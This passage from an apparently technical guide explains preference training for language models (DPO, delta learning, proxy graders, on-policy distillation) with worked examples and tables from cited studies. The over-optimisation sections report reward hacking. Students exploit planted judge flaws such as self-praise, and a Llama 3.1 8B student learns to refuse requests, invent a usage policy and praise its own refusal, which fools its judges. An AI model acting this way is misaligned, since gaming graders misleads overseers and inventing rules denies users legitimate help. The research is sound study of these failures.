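| Summaries and answers based on documents | The relevant passages. For summaries, leave out the reference | Balanced accuracy of nearly 0.8 with the source and below 0.6 without it |
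| Answers that must follow instructions | All the requirements, including any in the system prompt | Feedback helps a little if the judge sees the requirements and can do harm if it doesn't |
| Open-ended chat | Two answers to compare, a reference and an explanation of how to use it | About 79% agreement with people for open judges from 2024 |
| Professional work, such as legal essays | A reference answer and rules that cover disputed cases | Close to experts where the rules are clear. Where they aren't, judges tend to take the same side |
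| Research proposals | The experts' criteria, without the prompt behind the proposal | 60% for the best model in August 2026, against an estimated 77% for researchers |
| What readers will enjoy | Examples of what those readers liked | Poor, so ask the readers |

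## Training on pairs of better and worse answers

The simplest way to train on a judge's grades is to run DPO on pairs of a better and a worse answer, such as C over A for the ibuprofen question. DPO usually comes after SFT on the teacher's reference answers, because if the student never wrote anything as good as C, the judge could only choose among poor answers.

### The DPO loss

In SFT, the loss on a prompt x with reference answer y is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the student writes exactly y in response to x. The loss falls as this probability rises, and it doesn't compare y with any other answer.

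DPO uses two answers and a second copy of the student, frozen as it was at the end of SFT. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β × [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

- x is the prompt, y₊ the better answer and y₋ the worse one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the student in training gives to an answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it.
- log is the natural logarithm.
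- β is a constant that controls how strongly training holds the student to the frozen copy. A larger β keeps it closer.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

Papers usually call the frozen copy the "reference model", which has nothing to do with reference answers.

Suppose partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for answer C and −3 for answer A. The student is then about 7 times as likely as the frozen copy to write C, and about one-twentieth as likely to write A. With β = 0.1, the margin between them is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ −log 0.622 ≈ 0.47. At the start of training both log-ratios were 0, so the loss was log 2, or about 0.69. If the student had moved the same amount in the wrong direction, the loss would be about 0.97.

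The formula comes from RLHF, where training maximises a reward r minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the frozen copy. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β). Solving for r gives β × log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when subtracting one answer's reward from the other's. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, because β × log(π/π₀) acts as the reward, here 0.2 for C and −0.3 for A.

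The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.47, even though the student has become less likely to write C. This explains some of the failures described below.

### How much each stage contributes

Shi and colleagues ran the clearest test of the full recipe with reference answers. Their student first learned to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, it then compared five of its own answers. The answer with the highest average score became y₊ and the one with the lowest became y₋. Finally, the student trained on these pairs for one pass.

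The two students were Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had first fine-tuned on a public set of instructions. They tested both on AlpacaEval, with a correction for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts. Both benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers the student's answer to GPT-4's.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
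|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with a reward model, without SFT on the references | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with word overlap (ROUGE) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with the student judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
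| SFT, then DPO with the student judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| SFT, then DPO with a reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

DPO accounted for about a third to a half of the total gain, and SFT for the rest. Giving the student the reference while it judged, with the RefEval prompt, raised three of the four scores by about five points. It raised the fourth, Qwen's Arena-Hard score, by 2.3 points, which is about the margin of error.

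The reward model in the table is ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter grader whose training required human or AI preference labels. The Llama student trained with ArmoRM did about as well as the reference-guided one, and the Qwen student did slightly worse. A project that has reference answers but no suitable reward model can therefore probably do without one, at least for general chat. References helped most on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks they helped Qwen much less, which makes sense because a good story need not resemble the teacher's.

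Models also graded the final benchmarks, GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard, and the paper reports no human ratings of the trained students. The scores are good evidence that each stage moved the students towards answers these judges prefer, but weaker evidence that the students became more useful. When an 8-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4's answers 73% of the time, the result reflects how the benchmark measures quality as well as how good the model is.

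Shi and colleagues then repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker teacher:

| Training | AlpacaEval, DeepSeek-V3 references | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini references | Arena-Hard, DeepSeek-V3 references | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| DPO, judging without references | 67.5 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| DPO, judging with references | 73.1 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

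Judging with references still beat judging without them, so the method doesn't depend on a leading model. But the teacher's effect on the final student's score differed by benchmark. With the weaker teacher, the student scored almost 29 points lower on AlpacaEval, below the student that had skipped SFT and used ArmoRM alone. On Arena-Hard, its score barely dropped. SFT on the same references didn't score well, which is evidence against the explanation that GPT-4o favours answers shaped by a smaller model from its own family. Until someone repeats the experiment, the AlpacaEval result is a good reason to pay 40 dollars for the stronger teacher.

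### Whether grading adds anything to imitation

Two years earlier, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) had concluded in a well-known paper, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, that grading added very little. They noticed that popular open models had first learned to imitate GPT-3.5 and then trained on feedback from GPT-4. The improvement in the second stage might therefore come from the feedback, or just from GPT-4 being a better teacher than GPT-3.5.

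One study compared training on GPT-4's feedback with imitating GPT-4's answers, using the same set of prompts and several pre-trained models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. To test feedback, a student first imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and was then trained with DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 choosing the better answer in each pair. For most models, this raised win rates by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But students that only imitated GPT-4 on all the prompts did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

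The same model graded the training pairs and the final answers, using the same prompt. This should have favoured feedback, which makes the result more convincing.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible cause with a simulation. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The student either imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers or learns from 500,000 graded pairs of its own answers. The student improves by learning from graded pairs but ends up well below one that imitates the teacher, because its pairs contain hardly any good answers to reinforce. Graded pairs would work better than imitation if the student sometimes wrote answers better than the teacher's usual ones.

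This may explain much of the difference from the results of Shi and colleagues. Their students were stronger and had imitated the teacher on every prompt before grading began, so more of their answers were probably worth reinforcing. Shi and colleagues also sampled more answers for each prompt. If one student answer in ten is better than a typical teacher answer, two samples will include at least one such answer 19% of the time, and five samples 41%.

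The papers also differ in what they measured. Sharma and colleagues compared two ways of using a fixed set of prompts, while Shi and colleagues used the same prompts twice and measured what the second use added. The pairs differed too. Each of Sharma and colleagues' pairs contained one teacher answer and one student answer, so a student could learn to tell the teacher's answers from the student's instead of learning what made an answer good. However, they report that pairs of two student answers worked even less well in their setting.

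The student's underlying ability matters too. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference pairs of two students, and each kept roughly its own level:

| Student | Trained on pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Trained on pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The 2024 finding suggests that developers should use SFT on their best teacher's answers as a baseline before crediting the feedback for any gains. If the student is still far behind the teacher after this training, more or better reference answers may help more than grades.

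### How strong the grader must be

In an early direct comparison in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that AI labels worked about as well as human ones, but their main labeller was a large model. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, instead used OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters.

They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of answer pairs with human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The procedure had three steps:

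1. Train OPT-125M on part of the human labels, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO.
2. For each remaining pair, compute β × log(π/π₀) for both answers, using the trained OPT-125M as π and its SFT version as π₀, and label the answer with the higher value as better.
3. Train a larger student on these labels, and train an identical student on the human labels for the same pairs.

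A separate reward model scored the results. Students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters did about as well when trained on the small model's labels as on human ones, and often slightly better. When GPT-4 compared the two versions of five students on 100 prompts, the win rates were close to 50%. Labellers with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters did no better than the one with 125 million. GPT-4, which labelled from a prompt alone, sometimes did worse.

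The small labeller still depended on people, because it had learned from human labels for the same kind of data, but it needed fairly few of them. When the labeller was trained on one sixteenth of the dataset, or about 6,000 pairs, the student scored 4.31 on the reward model's scale, compared with 4.37 with human labels.

The small model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, so this result does not show that a tiny model can judge as well as a person. Where they disagreed, the reward model scored the small model's choice higher 44.3% of the time, so many of the disagreements were probably near ties or human mistakes. The test was also not very sensitive to the labels. Training a student only on pairs where the small model disagreed with the human annotators still raised the student's score by 1.79 points over the pre-trained model, compared with 2.61 for the full set. Much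 of that gain presumably came from SFT on the chosen answers, which taught the student to write like an assistant whichever answer was labelled better.

So a small grader can be good enough for broad preferences that it has learned from examples. It is a poor choice for the ibuprofen question, because the result gives no evidence that a 125-million-parameter model can accurately judge claims about the kidneys.

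### Learning from two weak models

DPO can also work without a grader. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from two weak models and labelled the larger model's answer as better. They called the difference in quality the delta, and argued that a student can learn from it even when both answers are worse than its own.

A toy experiment shows the effect clearly. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used 5.9 bold section headings per answer on average, and the researchers tried to make it use more:

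| Training data | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| No training | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |

Imitation moved the student towards using three headings. DPO trained it to prefer more headings over fewer. Because the pairs didn't show how many were too many, the student kept adding headings until nearly every word was one.

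The effect on general quality was smaller but in the same direction. The researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training, 56.1 after SFT on the remaining preferred answers, and 64.5 after DPO on the remaining pairs.

In another test, researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the training data contained no answers better than it could already write. Its average score rose slightly, to 64.3. When the researchers reversed the labels, training it to prefer the smaller model's answers, the average fell to 63.2.

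They then tried to replace the preference data for Tülu 3, a leading open recipe. That recipe collects answers from a pool of 22 models and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about 10,000 dollars. Geng and colleagues used two small models and no judge:

| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 |
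| Qwen 2.5 3B over Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The original data, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 57.5 on the same tests, almost the same as the untrained student. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. When GPT-4o relabelled these pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time. Training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, so using GPT-4o as a judge did not improve the result.

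The student had already imitated human-written and GPT-4o answers during SFT, so the process as a whole still used strong supervision. The experiment removes only the need for more of it at the preference stage.

### Why relative quality can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and one direction classifies every input correctly. A model's accuracy is 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle in degrees between its direction and the correct one.

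Suppose the student is 80% accurate, and two weaker models are 70% and 60% accurate. The three models' angles to the correct direction are 36°, 54° and 72°, with cosines of 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. Imitating the 70% model would move the student towards a worse direction than its own. Training on pairs instead moves the student along the difference between the two weak models. The part of this difference that points in the correct direction is 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28, and it would be positive however bad the two models were, as long as the one labelled better really is better.

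The difference also contains the weak models' errors, which point in other directions. Training helps at first if

(a₊ − a₋)(1 − a₀²) − a₀ × e > 0

where a₊, a₋ and a₀ are the cosines for the better model, the worse model and the student, and e measures how far the errors in the difference line up with the student's own. With the numbers above, the first term is 0.28 × (1 − 0.65), or about 0.10. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so e is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of weak models would improve this student.

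Some individual labels can therefore be wrong, as long as the better model is right more often on average. The formula also predicts that a stronger student gains less, since 1 − a₀² shrinks as the student improves. Training for too long lets the errors build up. Language models are far more complicated than this, and their errors may well be related, because they learn from much the same web pages.

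### Where it stops working

Geng and colleagues trained the same student on 21 datasets, one for each possible pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o scored samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Students improved more when the average gap between the two answers' scores was larger, but the gains levelled off above about 0.55 points. Once the better answers were about as good as the student's own, raising their quality further also made little difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the student, gave smaller gains than its gap would suggest.

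Two datasets made the student worse. Both paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from another strong model, of 32 or 14 billion parameters. During training the probabilities of both answers fell, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that when the worse answer is much better than anything the student writes, training the student to avoid it makes the student unlearn good behaviour.

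In mathematics, training pairs usually rank a correct solution above an incorrect one. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much correctness matters in *Decomposing the Delta* by training an 8-billion-parameter model on solutions from a 4-billion-parameter one. The student started at about 71.1% on mathematics. Ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones raised its score to 73.0%, but every other combination also helped, including ranking incorrect above correct, and the lowest score after training was 71.9%.

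Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That is possible, but if training can help even when a wrong solution is preferred to a right one, part of the gain may not depend on which answer is better. The spread of 1.1 points is small, and Geng and colleagues found that reversed labels did harm. Another experiment by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, in which a judge rated each solution, gives better evidence for the role of reasoning. Training on the 5,000 pairs that differed most in whether each step followed from the last worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

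A larger gap between the two models also helped on some tasks more than others. The training problems were in mathematics, but as Lee, Zhou and colleagues replaced the better model with stronger ones, the student's mathematics scores hardly changed while its science and programming scores kept rising.

### Shortcuts in the pairs

If one model writes all the better answers and another writes all the worse ones, a student can tell them apart by habits that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how serious this is. If the better model shows some habit in a share p₊ of its answers and the worse model in a share p₋, then someone who looks only at that habit can guess the label with accuracy

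½ + ½ × |p₊ − p₋|

Suppose the larger model, whose answers are labeled as better, uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Choosing the answer with bullet points, and guessing when that doesn't settle it, then picks the better answer 75% of the time. Only the better answer has bullet points in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. In another 38%, both answers have them or neither does, so a guess is right half the time, which adds 19%. More data doesn't remove this shortcut, because new pairs from the same two models follow the same pattern.

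Curci and colleagues took a judged dataset with answers from many models and made versions in which a single pair of models answered the same prompts. Training on the judged dataset raised the average score of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, by 4.8 points on four benchmarks, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other students also did worse with single pairs than with the judged data. Yet during training, the students were about 27 percentage points more successful at separating better answers from worse ones in the single-pair data, evidently because they were learning something that was easy to detect but not very useful.

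A basic classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, could tell which of two models had written a solution to a simple maths problem. It scored 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

When the researchers drew answers from nine models at three quality levels, still without a judge, three of the four students they tested improved more than with single pairs but remained well behind students trained on the judged data. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since nobody removed the shortcuts from a dataset while leaving everything else the same.

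These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who also trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on answers from one pair of Qwen models. Its average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than with the original judged data. The size of the student, the choice of pair, or the benchmarks may explain the difference. Teams that want to skip the judge should therefore test the idea on their own student before generating a full dataset.

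Sampling both answers from the student avoids this problem, because p₊ and p₋ are then equal unless the judge's choices make them differ. This is a good argument for the recipe of Shi and colleagues, although a judge that favors bullet points would reintroduce the shortcut.

### What the Olmo 3 developers adopted

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the use of delta learning in a full-scale project. For the reasoning version, the developers paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts. They filtered only the better answers, since mistakes in the worse ones may be useful.

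The 7-billion-parameter student had already learned from over two million examples, and imitation had stopped helping:

| Training | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.3 |
| More SFT, on the answers by Qwen3 32B | 64.5 |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 72.9 |

Qwen3 32B itself averages 83.2, so a teacher can be much stronger than the student and still be a bad model to imitate. The developers suspect that Qwen3 32B's answers were worse than those the student had already learned from. DPO also prepared the student better for reinforcement learning, which in a separate set of runs brought the average to 74.1 after DPO and to 71.9 without it.

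For the chat version, the developers kept the Qwen pairs and added pairs chosen by a judge. They first tried to update an older judged dataset by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the answers, but the student did no better than with the old data, and sometimes worse. They think the new answers were all so good that the two in each pair hardly differed. They therefore included answers by weak models in every set and always took the worst answer as y₋. *Olmo 3* describes these changes as critical, and the two kinds of pairs as complementary.

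DPO on the full mixture raised the 7-billion-parameter chat model's score from 21.8 to 43.3 on AlpacaEval and from 65.1 to 79.6 on the MATH benchmark. But two of the three programming scores fell slightly, and the 32-billion-parameter version's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9.

### The pull towards long answers

The Olmo 3 developers also noticed that preference data often rewards wordiness, and they changed the chat data to encourage shorter answers. Curci and colleagues measured how often the better answer was the longer one in several datasets:

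| Source of the pairs | Better answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, chosen by a judge (OLMo 2 data) | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |

The judged pairs have only a slight bias towards longer answers, while the Qwen and Gemma pairs have a strong one. The OLMo 2 pairs don't have a strong length bias, but students trained on them still did poorly, so length is not the only shortcut.

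Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful information. C, the best ibuprofen answer, has 43 words, and A has 7. A student model that sees many pairs like this could learn to add important warnings or just to add words, and the loss is the same either way.

A common remedy is to divide each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the number of tokens in its answer. Otherwise, small changes in the probability of every token add up to a large log-ratio for a long answer, so the margin is easier to widen when answers are long. Curci and colleagues used this version of the loss throughout, and their single-pair students still did badly.

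Developers can also choose the pairs more carefully. Before training, they can count how often y₊ is the longer answer and test how well a simple classifier predicts the labels from length and formatting alone. If it predicts them too well, they can add pairs in which the better answer is shorter. For the ibuprofen question, they could pair C with a long, confident answer that covers the history of both drugs but never mentions the kidneys.

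## Training against continuing feedback from the teacher

A fixed set of preference pairs goes out of date as the student changes. Once DPO has made "Yes, it's safe" very unlikely, further training on the pair of C over A teaches the student little about ibuprofen. By then the student may have developed a new fault, such as listing a dozen rare side effects before mentioning the kidneys, and the old pairs may contain no example of it. The remedy is to keep sampling and grading new answers during training.

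Training a model directly on a teacher's grades requires many of them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) needed roughly 150,000 grades from a leading model, each with a detailed critique, to train an 8-billion-parameter model this way. At ten minutes each, a person would need 25,000 hours to produce that many.

There are two ways to reduce the computation needed for feedback. A proxy grader, which takes less computation to run than the teacher, can judge the student's text most of the time. Or the teacher can score the text token by token, which takes much less computation than writing a critique.

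### Over-optimisation

A proxy grader has the same weakness as the reward model in RLHF. If a student trains against it for too long, the student learns to give answers that the grader overrates, and the grader's scores keep rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. For example, if the grader gives credit for every warning, the student may give ibuprofen users so many warnings that they can no longer tell which ones matter.

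Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the effect by planting known flaws in a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubric scores from a larger model and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a fixed layout, a blessing, or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the student learned to produce the feature, and its total score then kept climbing while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

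Over-optimisation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so no fixed number of steps is safe. The student began to exploit a flaw sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, it began to exploit the favoured words at step 116 but self-praise only at step 478. If a medical proxy rewarded extra warnings, the student would probably exploit this early, since good medical answers already contain warnings.

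Training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with the unaltered judge raised it to 47.4. Some of the harm did not show up on a general chat benchmark graded by a model. In the instruction-following runs, the student that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on that benchmark, higher than the 8.5 scored by the student trained with the unaltered judge.

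### Two tasks without a right answer

Ye and Benton tested whether occasional critiques from a teacher can keep a proxy useful. They chose two tasks that no program can grade:

| | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Teacher | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | Plan the best first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal, in 1,000 words |
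| Training prompts | 500 | About 300 |
| Test prompts | 150 | About 60 |
| Gain from training directly on the teacher's scores | 39 points out of 100 | 18 points out of 100 |

In both cases the proxy started as the same model as the student. The teacher critiqued each answer and then scored it from 0 to 100.

The last row of the table sets the scale for everything else. Ye and Benton report each method's result as the performance gap recovered:

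Gap recovered = (score after training − starting score) / (score after training directly on the teacher's scores − starting score)

A method that raises the stories' score by 31 points therefore recovers 31/39, or about 80%.

With only the teacher's grading instructions, the proxy recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans. Even these figures overstate how well the proxy would do without the teacher, because the researchers had the teacher check the student every 50 to 100 steps and used the last version before the student's scores began to fall. Developers with no access to the teacher wouldn't know when to stop training.

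### The loop

The first way to improve the proxy is to rewrite its instructions. For stories, the loop works like this:

1. The current student writes new stories.
2. The teacher critiques and scores them, and the researchers keep all the results for reuse.
3. The teacher reads ten stories with its own critiques and the proxy's, and writes a rubric meant to bring the proxy's scores closer to its own. It repeats this to produce 20 candidate rubrics.
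4. The proxy tries out each rubric on 800 stories that the teacher has scored. The three rubrics that bring it closest to the teacher form the new proxy.
5. The student trains for 50 steps. The proxy grades each story six times, and the average is the reward.
6. The teacher scores 100 of the student's latest stories. If the average hasn't clearly fallen since the last check, training continues from step 5. If it has, training stops and the loop returns to step 1.

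The frequent checks are necessary because the researchers found over-optimisation hard to reverse once it had happened.

The second way is to fine-tune the proxy itself. It first learns to reproduce the teacher's critiques and scores of the untrained student's answers. Then, every few hundred steps, the teacher critiques a new batch of answers and the proxy learns from those critiques. For stories, the smallest version started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 every 500 steps, while the largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps.

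| Proxy grader | Gap recovered, stories | Fewer teacher grades, stories | Gap recovered, plans | Fewer teacher grades, plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's grading instructions only | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Rubrics, rewritten during training | Up to 35% | 50 times | About 35% | 30 times |
| Fine-tuned, starting with 3,000 to 9,000 critiques | About 80% | Up to 20 times | 100% | 10 times |
| Fine-tuned, starting with 20,000 critiques | 100% | 3 times | – | – |

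Rubrics helped with stories, but rewrites after the first added little. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the plain instructions. Most of the teacher's grades were used to choose rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Showing the proxy a few of the teacher's gradings as examples mostly didn't help, although using separate examples for each story prompt also recovered about 35%. It didn't help to pick the stories on which the proxy was least certain or disagreed most with the teacher.

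Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needs a large first batch of critiques. Fine-tuning the story proxy on only a small number lowered its agreement with the teacher.

A further experiment shows why the critiques must also be fresh. Ye and Benton took the fine-tuned proxy from each round and trained a new student against it from the beginning. All the proxies agreed with the teacher about equally well on the untrained student's stories, but after several hundred steps of training, the later proxies agreed with the teacher better. Students trained with the proxy from the second or third round recovered the whole gap, while those trained with the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the untrained student's stories, did not.

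### Critiques and scores

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the teacher's scores alone, using as many stories as in the largest version. In every round, the student over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps. Each update made the proxy agree with the teacher again, but only briefly.

A likely reason is that a score doesn't show what is wrong with a story. If the teacher gives a story 62, the fault could be a cliché or a hole in the plot. A proxy trained only on scores can learn to predict them from anything that happens to accompany quality, such as long sentences, and the student can then raise its proxy score by lengthening its sentences without improving its stories. A proxy trained on critiques identifies the fault before it gives a score, and a fault such as a cliché still counts as one after the student's style has changed.

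The teacher's scores may not be necessary. In one variant, the proxy saw the teacher's comments without the scores, used them to write its own gradings, and then learned to produce those gradings without the comments. This recovered about 80% of the gap for stories, as much as learning from comments and scores together. The result suggests that an expert who can explain what is wrong with an answer doesn't also need to score it consistently.

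The comparison has a weakness, however, because the score-only proxy differed in two ways. It hadn't seen the critiques, and it couldn't reason before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these differences. Liu and Yu's team trained small Qwen3 judges to match gpt-oss-120b, an open model that served as the teacher. Students over-optimised against judges that gave a score immediately, and rubrics written by the teacher didn't prevent this. Judges that had learned the teacher's written reasoning produced students that the teacher rated highly. Reasoning alone was not enough, because the judges also had to learn from the teacher's reasoning and not just its scores.

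The two kinds of judge had agreed with the teacher to a similar degree on a fixed test set, so such a test is a poor predictor of how reliable a proxy will remain during training.

But the high ratings were undeserved. Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add a note saying the refusal was appropriate. These answers fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

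A better proxy reduces the gap between proxy and teacher but doesn't correct the teacher's own blind spots. This limits what Ye and Benton's results mean, because the same teacher trained the proxy and measured the outcome. Recovering 100% of the gap means that Claude Opus scored the student as highly as if Opus had graded every answer during training, which doesn't establish that readers would enjoy the stories.

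### Advantage correlation

To compare proxies without a full training run, Ye and Benton measure how closely each one follows the teacher on answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for that prompt. For one prompt, the correlation is

ρ = mean(A₁ × A₂) / (s₁ × s₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the teacher's and the proxy's advantages for each answer, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. The advantage correlation is the average of ρ over all prompts.

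Suppose the teacher and a proxy score four of the ibuprofen answers as follows:

| Answer | Teacher's score | Proxy's score | Teacher's advantage | Proxy's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes, it's safe | 20 | 50 | −30 | −5 | 150 |
| D: never combine them | 40 | 40 | −10 | −15 | 150 |
| B: fine occasionally, may raise blood pressure | 60 | 60 | +10 | +5 | 50 |
| C: the complete answer | 80 | 70 | +30 | +15 | 450 |

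The mean product is 200 and the standard deviations are 22.4 and 11.2, so the correlation is ρ = 200/250 = 0.8. If the correlation on a second prompt is only 0.2, the average over both is 0.5. The proxy scores A too highly, which lowers the correlation. Adding ten points to the proxy's score for every answer would not change the correlation, because the average would also rise by ten. This suits the measure's purpose, since this kind of reinforcement learning uses only the advantages.

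In theory, a small training step changes the teacher's average score in proportion to the mean product, so the student should improve when the correlation is positive. In practice, a related estimate calculated from the training updates themselves predicted progress almost throughout, even while the teacher's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, caused this mismatch.

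The measure is more useful for choosing between proxies built in the same way, where the one with the higher correlation usually did better. But measuring the correlation well takes about a thousand teacher grades, and the whole rubric run for stories used only about 3,000. The correlation also falls during training, so one measurement at the start isn't enough.

Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. Results varied considerably between runs that used the same data but different random seeds, though the differences between methods were larger. They also used a model as the expert, and human experts may be harder for a proxy to imitate. This limitation matters less for a project whose teacher is a model.

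### Scoring every token

A proxy grader gives an entire answer one score. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have written that token at that point.
3. Each token gets a reward, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus that of the student's.
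4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

In symbols, the reward for token yₜ is

Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | text so far) − log π(yₜ | text so far)

where π_T is the teacher and π the student. Suppose the student starts its ibuprofen answer with "No, you should never", and it gave "never" a probability of 0.5 where the teacher gives it 0.05. The reward is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, so "never" becomes less likely. If the student later writes "kidneys" with a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is log 3 = +1.1.

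Training minimises the expected sum of −Aₜ over the student's own answers. This expected sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. It is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write. This usually requires an open-weight teacher, preferably one that splits text into the same tokens as the student. One probability per token is enough. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that comparing the 4 to 64 most likely tokens at each position gave about the same results.

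Because the teacher doesn't write anything, it needs only a single pass over each answer. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these results from the developers of Qwen3, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating teacher answers | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

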